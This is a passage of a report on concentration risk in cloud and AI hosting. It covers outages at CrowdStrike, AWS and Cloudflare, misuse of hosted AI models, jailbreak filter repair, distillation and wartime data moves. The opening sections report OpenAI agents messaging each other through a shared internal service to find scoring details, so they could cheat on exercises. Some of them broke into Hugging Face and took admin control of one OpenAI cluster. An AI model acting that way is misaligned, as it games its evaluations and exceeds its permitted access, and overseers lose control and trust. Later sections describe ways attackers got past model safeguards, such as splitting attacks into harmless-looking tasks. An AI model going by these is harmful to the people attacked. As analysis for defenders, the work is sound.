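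OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* through METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the exercises were scored, which would help them cheat on the impossible ones.

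The effort was pointless even for the agents' own purposes. Most of them already had the right codes but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version made no such check.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. They entered through the part of the platform that processes datasets and spread to several internal clusters. OpenAI adds that the intruding agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and collected credentials from machines in four regions. Hosting across several regions protects against floods and power cuts, but less so against an intruder who collects credentials.

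The worst breach of a host like this would be one in which an intruder altered a popular model, since everyone who downloaded it would receive the altered version. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. When it published this account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customers' data.

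According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew who had attacked Hugging Face. An alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it disclosed its role on July 21. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI has since restricted its agents' internet access, created more isolated test environments and quarantined the model mainly responsible.

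The case also shows a drawback of relying on hosted AI for defense. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face still supports safeguards on hosted models but advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

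METR investigated only July 7 to 13 in any depth. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their evidence is strongest on what the agents under investigation did and why. Evidence for the extent of the damage at Hugging Face comes mostly from the two companies' own statements.

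### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of intrusion. The company frequently sends its sensors files of new detection rules so they can recognize the latest attack methods. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports that airlines canceled nearly 7,000 flights and that the failure also disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centers.

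CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a counting error. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first several rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to check it. One of the rules released on July 19 required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that checked new rules before release did not catch the problem because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

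CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). That protected computers that had not yet received it, but customers still had to restore the ones that had crashed, at first by hand. Recovery took well over a hundred times as long as the file had been in circulation, with more than 97% of sensors back by July 24 and about 99% by July 29.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the loss. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare had the largest total loss, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike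 Disruption*. Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller firms, public services and losses that one company's failure caused others, so the full cost was higher.

CrowdStrike is not a cloud provider, and many of the computers that crashed were in its customers' own offices and airports. Running their own machines did not protect these customers because they had all given one supplier the power to change software deep inside Windows. Cloud hosting may even have helped some of them recover. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* finds that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than cloud-based systems did. It also warns insurers against using this event alone to model a future cloud failure, since the faulty file hit both physical and cloud-based systems.

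### AWS and Cloudflare, late 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage in the US-EAST-1 region lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 PM the next day. DynamoDB was working normally again by 2:40 AM, but the service that distributes traffic among customers' machines had intermittent connection errors from 5:30 AM until 2:09 PM.

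Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) identifies the cause of the outage as a race condition, a fault that appears only when automatic processes run in a particular order. One program planned which internet addresses the database should use, and another put the plans into effect. When they ran in the wrong order, other systems could no longer find the database. The region, US-EAST-1, has several availability zones, but they gave no protection because they all shared one address plan.

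The failure affected 142 AWS services, according to PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet*. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat and Venmo among the products that went down. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, and heise's *AWS Outage* calls the database in that one region a single point of failure. Most users of these products had never chosen AWS and would have had no reason to know they depended on it.

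Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. On December 5, 2025, it began returning errors instead of web pages, and it took 25 minutes to recover. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it carries, and that it started with an attempt to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. React's developers had disclosed the flaw, which could let a stranger run code on a site's server, earlier that week. They rated its severity 10 out of 10, according to TechInformed.

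Cloudflare's firewall had to inspect larger requests to catch attacks on the flaw. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025), engineers were rolling out this change gradually when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, so they made a second change to turn it off. They made that change without a gradual rollout, and it brought down part of the network.

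The failure hit only customers who used an older version of Cloudflare's software with its standard set of protective rules, according to Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Outage on December 5 Hits 28% of Global HTTP Traffic*. (The headline is exaggerated, since the 28% refers to Cloudflare's own traffic.) Customers on the newer version stayed online. Cloudflare was replacing the older version and presumably had not kept both for safety, but having both limited the damage, as advocates of software diversity would predict.

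It was Cloudflare's second large failure in three weeks. A change to a database's permissions caused the first, on November 18, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* describes it as unrelated to any attack. After the second failure, Cloudflare (2025) prioritized a plan called Code Orange: Fail Small over all other work. The plan aims to keep one mistake from becoming a major outage.

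### Staged rollout and the cost of waiting

CrowdStrike's rules and Cloudflare's firewall change were both meant to protect customers quickly. A system that can send protection to every customer within minutes can spread a mistake just as fast, and engineers have the least time to test urgent changes. Microsoft made the opposite error with its signing keys. After replacing keys caused an outage, it stopped replacing them, and an old key that it left in service was later used in a theft.

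The usual remedy is staged rollout, in which the supplier sends an update to a small group first, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger groups. Raghavan and Schneier suggest 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and argue that the CrowdStrike update would not have been a major failure if the company had done this. If the crashes had been spread evenly, a first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

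The price is that customers in the later groups stay exposed while they wait. With stages of 1%, 10% and 100% and a wait of t hours between them, the average customer gets the update 1.89t hours late (9% of customers wait t hours and 90% wait 2t). Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, and one update in 500 has a serious fault. Half of these faults show up at once, and the other half only after several hours, but always within twelve. Suppose also that attackers breach one unprotected customer an hour in quiet times and 50 an hour during a mass attack. On average, each update then has these effects:

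| Wait between stages | Customers who suffer an outage | Extra breaches, quiet times | Extra breaches, mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 101 | 2 | 95 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 23 | 1,134 |

If one breach does as much harm as ten outages, a one-hour wait is best in quiet times. During the mass attack, the provider should send the update to everyone immediately and accept the risk of an outage. The two choices are equally good at about five breaches an hour. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why no single rule about testing suits every update. A supplier needs to know how quickly faults usually appear and how fast attackers are moving, but it may not know either during an emergency.

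The faulty CrowdStrike file would have been easy to catch. Computers crashed as soon as they used the new rule, so releasing it to a small group first, even for a few minutes, would have exposed the problem while adding almost nothing to customers' risk. CrowdStrike already released the sensor software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent rules out faster because they respond to new threats. Since the outage, it has released rules to a series of widening groups, waiting after each, and has let customers decide when to accept them. A hospital that delays new rules by a day will avoid most bad ones, but it will also go that day without protection against the newest attacks.

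Hosted services can often wait longer to deploy a fix than suppliers of installed software can. Microsoft repaired the Entra ID flaw before it became public, so the quiet column of the table probably applied. Cloudflare could not wait as long because the React flaw was already public.

Staging also misses some faults. If a fault affects one customer in a thousand and the first group contains a thousand randomly chosen customers, there is a 37% chance that none of them will have the problem. Such a fault harms few customers, though they may be important ones, such as hospitals that all use the same unusual equipment. The fault behind the AWS outage was already in place and was triggered by unlucky timing, so staging a new update would not have caught it. Giving different parts of the region separate address plans would have been better protection. On December 5, Cloudflare used a staged rollout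 for only one of its two changes.

### Do markets reward brittleness?

Raghavan and Schneier think that failures like CrowdStrike's result from companies' financial incentives. Spare systems, slow releases and limited access to customers' machines all cost money now but help only when something goes wrong. A supplier that skips them looks more efficient until it fails, and then its customers and the public bear most of the cost. Regulators' penalties are small, lawsuits settle, insurance reduces the loss and share prices recover, so taking the risk makes financial sense for the company.

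CrowdStrike's finances fit this account. At the end of July 2024, it had $4.0 billion in cash, less than Parametrix estimated the outage had just cost the Fortune 500. It also told customers that its standard contract limits its liability and reassured them about its financial strength. Microsoft's logs are an even clearer example. Microsoft charged extra for the logs that exposed the 2023 intrusion, so customers on cheaper plans could not detect Microsoft's own failure. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge.

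Customers have the same incentives, as Raghavan and Schneier acknowledge. Most had no backup in case their security software failed, because a backup would also have cost money. They propose that suppliers deliberately and repeatedly break their own systems to find weaknesses, as Netflix does with a tool called Chaos Monkey. They compare this to the crash tests that American regulators perform on cars. Because software changes constantly, they want regulators to require ongoing testing instead of a fixed list of tests.

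A defender of large providers can reply that self-hosting leads to many smaller failures that nobody adds up. Suppose a thousand firms run their own systems and each is down for 20 hours a year, at different times. If they all move to a provider that goes down for 15 hours once every two years, their combined downtime falls from 20,000 hours a year to an average of 7,500, though only the provider's outage will make the news. By the reasoning of Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, the move is still a mistake if simultaneous outages do more than 2.7 times as much harm per hour. That might be true for airlines, which can normally rebook passengers on one another's flights, but it probably isn't for a thousand unrelated small shops.

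The reply is a reasonable defense of size, but it does not excuse CrowdStrike. A large supplier can send updates in stages just as a small one can, and it can spread the cost over more customers. Raghavan and Schneier are concerned about consolidation, but they are just as concerned about the hundreds of little-known companies that each perform one essential task, any of which can stop the whole system. If a service needs 30 suppliers and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 will be working only 97% of the time. At least one will be down for about 260 hours a year, compared with 26 hours if the service needs only three. Adding suppliers makes a service more reliable only if one can take over from another.

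### What these cases can't show about rates

Incidents like these show which failures are possible, how far they can spread and how long they take to repair. They are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, because the public record is not a representative sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has broad and significant effects, such as the failure of a large share of control plane requests. A small firm whose server breaks down for a day publishes nothing. Comparing famous cloud outages with the few self-hosted outages that make the news would therefore exaggerate the danger of the cloud. For security flaws, the record is biased the other way, because providers can fix flaws in their own services without telling anyone.

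The most serious events are also too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency precisely. Suppose that in ten years exactly one theft has given an intruder access to nearly every customer of a major provider. If such thefts occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from one in about 400 years to one every two years. An insurer or a government concerned mainly with the worst-case loss would want to know which end of that range is closer to the truth, and it cannot learn that from the 2023 intrusion alone.

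Counting near misses, as aviation authorities do, gives more information. If the Entra ID flaw is included because it had a similar reach, there were two such events in the ten years. The plausible rate is then between one in about 40 years and slightly more than two every three years, a range that is still wide but proportionally narrower than the one without near misses. Both events happened at Microsoft, however, and the Board found that other large providers had stronger controls over their keys, so the rate at Google or AWS may be quite different. The frequency of intrusions like the one at Hugging Face is even harder to estimate, because AI agents capable of them had existed for only a short time. Better estimates would require providers to report the flaws they repair and the minutes of service they lose. In 2024, the Board asked for more disclosure of flaws and incidents, even where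 no law requires it.

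## Mass attacks on AI services and the limits of central safeguards

Cloud providers publish little about near misses, but some AI companies now publish reports on the misuse they catch on their services. In these cases the attackers use the model as customers, or pretend to be customers, rather than breaking into the provider. They often use thousands of accounts at once. Some want help hacking other organizations, and others want to copy the model.

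### What a host can see and change

A company that hosts a model handles every request to it. It can compare requests from different accounts, close accounts, ask users to prove their identity, change the filters that screen requests and answers, and withdraw the model. Each change applies to every user immediately. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, because downloaded copies keep working.

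Comparing accounts matters because harmful requests often look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and charged users for messages. The characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the charges nor the deception.

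A hypothetical example shows how much a host gains by combining data from many accounts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests has a certain suspicious form, and each account sends 100 requests a day. Among a million ordinary accounts, about 4,700 will send two or more such requests each day by chance, so the host can't ban accounts for that. But if 500 accounts that share a payment method each send two, the group has sent 1,000 suspicious requests, when chance would produce about 50.

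A host can also catch an operation before it reaches the public. Anthropic traced about 70 websites disguised as independent local newsrooms to one French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had responded.

However, a host can miss misuse of its own service. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators. Some business customers buy a service that keeps no record of their requests, and Anthropic found people using such a service to hide what they were asking. Offering customers more privacy leaves a host with less data to compare.

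### How a host repairs its filters

Even strong defenses against jailbreaks have failed within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore propose that hosts concentrate on repairing their filters quickly instead of trying to make them perfect. Their defensive cycle works like this:

1. The host reviews answers after sending them and finds one that the model should have refused. It then looks at the prompt that produced it.
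2. Another model works out what trick the prompt used and writes up to 1,000 new prompts that apply the same trick to other harmful requests.
3. The host trains a filter on these prompts and on harmless ones. The filter is a smaller model that reads each request before the main model does. The host sets its cutoff so that it refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.
4. The host puts the new filter in front of the main model, where it screens requests from every account.

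Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three models, giving the filter one example of each strategy. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions the filter had not seen. Much of the gain came from training on variants of the examples. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the filter trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% when it also trained on 1,000 variants of each.

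The 15-fold figure is the better guide to real use because attackers change their prompts when a filter starts to block them, but it may still be optimistic. The attacks came from programs following set methods, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and an attacker who knew how the filter learns could design prompts to exploit it.

The benefit also depends on how soon the host notices the attack. Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 1,000 times a day and it works half the time. Without a repair, it would succeed 15,000 times in 30 days. If the host repairs the filter after one day and cuts the success rate 15-fold, the total falls to about 1,500. If the repair takes ten days, the total is about 5,700, and even a perfect filter would leave 5,000.

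Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response is a poor defense when a single answer can do great harm. The host repairs the filter only after the first answers have gone out, so rapid response works much better against a fraud that needs thousands of messages than against a request for one dangerous piece of technical information.

Companies already use such cycles. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) mentions Anthropic's safeguards as one example, but also shows that attackers can corrupt the update process, which would spread the resulting mistakes to every user. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's staff confirm each failure, one AI agent generates training examples, and another checks them against the evidence. Sangfor learns about harmful subjects the filter missed mainly from customers, such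 as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. It uses each customer's reports to train the filter's next version.

### Hacking campaigns on hosted models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses, and they divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it found them,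 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. Its investigation took ten days, which is long compared with the attacks. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get into a system, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes on it. If Anthropic had closed accounts only at the end of the investigation, the group would have had time for many more attempts. Claude's errors also held the attackers back, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Afterward, Anthropic improved its filters for hacking requests and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

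Attackers in 2026 moved just as quickly. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, ran some of them. In one case, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did.

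Users' technical skill no longer helps a host identify the most dangerous ones, because AI lets beginners run complex attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses.

Stolen credentials are harder for a host to deal with than fraudulent accounts. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software uses to access a hosted model, and the host bills the customer for that use. Customers often leave keys exposed in public code or mobile apps, where criminals search for them. A stolen key belongs to a real customer with a real payment method and a history of normal use, and closing the account also cuts off that customer.

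One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for roughly three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The activist targeted 42 organizations, most of them connected to European politics, and got into at least 14. Anthropic says that in every case the thieves took the keys from customers and never entered its own systems.

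These periods of three weeks and a month are the clearest published indications of how long such misuse can last, and both are far longer than a break-in takes. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel ones. The published cases therefore can't show what share of attackers a host catches or how many it stops on the first day.

### Copying a model through its answers

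Developers often use distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival with accounts on a service can distill its model without permission and without access to the weights. This produces a less exact copy than stealing the weights would, but the original developer has no control over it. Anthropic warns that the copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

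In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is a request and its answer. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. It gave these approximate minimum counts:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
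|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

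The September counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek are far higher than the February ones. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the bans and publicity clearly did not stop either company. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by Anthropic's count the campaign still collected 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

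Bans failed largely because accounts are easy to replace. Resellers run networks of false accounts, one with more than 20,000, and mix copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. At its peak, the campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account.

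Suppose each replacement account costs $20. If the host closes each account after ten days, the copier pays about 0.2 cents per exchange for accounts, or about $350,000 for 151 million exchanges. Closing each account after one day raises the cost tenfold to $3.5 million, which a large company might still pay.

Making the answers less useful to copiers may work better. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, because the full text is especially valuable for training. Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards, so Fable's defenses partly shifted the copying to other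 models.

In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) therefore recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers share what they detect. The agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024 and note that copiers' software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one. They also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful as training data. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

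Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its counts deserve some caution. The three agencies' advisory supports the general charge. It names five of the same companies plus StepFun, and also covers the copying of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not yet publicly answered Anthropic's first accusations. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and objects to the fraud, the secrecy and the lack of permission.

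### Attackers who go elsewhere

Hosting also gives attackers a single system to beat. Once one person finds a jailbreak, anyone who learns it can use it on any account until the host fixes the filter. One of the copying companies sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Separately run copies of an open-weight model share this weakness, and nobody can fix them all. Using different models gives some protection, though jailbreaks often transfer between them.

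After a host repairs its filter, determined users can look for another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a service that resold several companies' models to scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days and rewrote its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

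A host's safeguards can prevent only the harm that attackers could not do with the next best model available to them. If a hosted model would help a criminal break into 100 companies and a free, downloadable one would help with 80, blocking the criminal from the hosted model prevents only 20 break-ins.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that this gap is closing. Its joint report with the House's China committee, which the two Republican chairs released on November 20, concerns American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs cite an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth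 of computing.

The report illustrates the danger with an example from South Korea, where attackers broke into several of the largest banks in late September and early October. According to press accounts that the chairs cite, the attackers used a free Chinese hacking tool powered at least partly by a DeepSeek model. If an attacker runs such a model privately, no provider can stop them by closing their account.

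### Why organizations choose open weights

Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports the House investigation's finding that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The investigation's three main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's machines. One of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

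The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products without disclosing the models' origin.

The comparison is stronger for dependence than for control. Equipment that a supplier maintains may give the supplier a way in, whereas Alibaba has no connection to a copy of Qwen that runs on somebody else's machines. But training could leave a model with hidden weaknesses or biases, and the House report warns that ordinary tests may miss them.

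The first argument for open weights is continuity. A downloaded model keeps working when its developer's service fails, and its owner decides when to replace it. Airbnb's copy would still go down if its hosting provider did, but Airbnb could move it to another provider. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do that without the developer's cooperation. When the safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in, the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The model family that worries the House chairs was thus useful to a defender, partly because no outside company controlled the defender's use of the model.

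People who run a downloaded copy of a model also know which model is answering. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords in this way. Running the model on the company's own machines would have prevented that.

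Outsiders can also study and change an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Research on central safeguards depends on this. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, two of the three models under attack were open-weight, as were the filter and the model that wrote the variants. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026.

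That number is also a security problem. Models derived from the same weights are likely to share flaws, much as self-hosted Exchange servers did, and each owner has to find and install any fix. Open weights remove the dependence on a central host, but they still leave a monoculture, without the central repair that would make it easier to defend.

The House chairs support some use of open weights. Their 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation into whether American organizations have to choose between expensive or closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, told Smalley that the report matters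 because it identifies the risks of the United States not competing seriously in this market. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Good American open-weight models would let companies like Airbnb keep the advantages of running their own copy of a model without depending on a Chinese developer. They would do less to prevent misuse, because a criminal could remove their safeguards about as easily as those of the Chinese models.

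## Cloud hosting in wartime: Ukraine and the Gulf

The attackers in the cases so far worked over the internet. In a war, an attacker can also bomb a data center or capture the town around it. Software patches can't prevent that, and the data survives only if its owner has a copy somewhere the enemy can't or won't strike. In 2022 Ukraine copied much of its government's data to American companies' data centers in other countries and kept its public services working. In 2026 Iranian drones hit AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some AWS customers lost data permanently.

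### Moving a government's data out of Ukraine

Before the invasion, Ukrainian law barred government bodies from storing or processing data in the public cloud, so the government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, and colleagues in parliament saw that missiles and artillery could reach those buildings. On February 17, 2022, a week before Russian troops crossed the border, parliament amended the law to let agencies move their data to the cloud, including to data centers abroad.

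Agencies then had to move the data quickly. Amazon (2022) describes a meeting with Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, a Thursday, about bringing in Snowballs, rugged storage devices that AWS ships to customers with too much data to send over a network. The first ones reached Kraków, Poland, on Saturday morning and Ukraine by early Sunday. By the war's fourth month, AWS had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies and other organizations. Sending that much over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about two and a half years.

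PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukraine's population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers in Ukraine to the cloud in less than 45 days. Its head of IT said the bank wanted to depend less on hardware that the war might destroy, and that it intended to stay in the cloud afterward.

Microsoft worked with Fedorov's ministry and more than 90 officials in charge of digital services across the government. Within ten weeks they had transferred many of the central government's most important systems. Microsoft valued the free technology it had committed to this work at $107 million. It said it had helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies.

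### Attacks on the servers that stayed

Russia aimed an early cruise missile attack at a Ukrainian government data center, according to Microsoft. In the occupied southern region of Kherson, Russian forces seized local data centers and network equipment. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a policy brief from NATO's cyber defense research center, the CCDCOE, cites the seizures as an example of how control of territory becomes control of data. An occupier who holds the machines can switch them off and read any unencrypted data on them.

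Cyberattacks began hours before the ground invasion. On February 23, Russia launched Foxblade, a wiper, which is malicious software that erases a computer's disks. Microsoft describes three parts to such attacks:

1. The intruders get into a network, often by tricking somebody into giving up a password.
2. They plant the wiper on the machines they have reached.
3. Other software copies the wiper to more computers in the same network, such as that of an entire ministry.

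Microsoft saw several waves of these attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. The attackers typically hit hundreds of computers first, then tried to spread to thousands. They aimed the wipers at networks that organizations ran on their own premises. A wiper that erases an office's computers does not erase a copy of the data stored in another country, but an intruder with an administrator's password for the cloud account might be able to delete that copy.

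### How much the cloud explains

Microsoft concludes that missiles and wiper malware had limited effect on the Ukrainian government's operations partly because it had dispersed its data into the public cloud. Microsoft and Amazon are the main sources for how much data Ukraine moved and what that achieved, and both sell the cloud services they praise. In the same report, Microsoft also criticizes governments that concentrate their systems in national data centers, which compete with its products.

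The timing somewhat weakens Microsoft's conclusion. The first wipers struck on February 23, three days before the first Snowballs reached Poland, and Microsoft's part of the move took ten weeks. Most of the government's data was therefore probably still in Ukraine during the first attacks, and something else must have limited the damage then. The cloud's contribution is clearer for the months that followed.

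Microsoft offers other explanations too. It and other security companies could send new protective software to any computer connected to the internet, whether in a ministry or a cloud data center, so a ministry could benefit from central updates while keeping its own servers. Russia also confined its wipers to particular Ukrainian networks, unlike NotPetya, the self-spreading program it released against Ukraine in 2017, which spread to other countries. Less cautious attackers might have done more damage.

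Between August and October 2025, NATO researchers, who have no cloud services to sell, surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organizations in government, the armed forces, business and civil society. Most thought that servers inside Ukraine were in more danger from Russian attacks than data abroad was from foreign laws. For that reason, one government official accepted foreign clouds as a practical necessity despite concerns about sovereignty. The sample is small, and the study measures what Ukrainians believe about the risk, not how many records they would have lost by keeping everything at home. The researchers also worry about Ukraine's dependence on American companies, a separate drawback of foreign hosting.

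### Drones in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS had opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the UAE in 2022, each with three availability zones. On March 1, at about four in the afternoon local time, one of the UAE zones lost power, and a second failed later. By the next morning, one of Bahrain's zones was also failing. AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that a strike close to a Bahrain site had damaged it, according to notices archived by the outage tracker Pingoru in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

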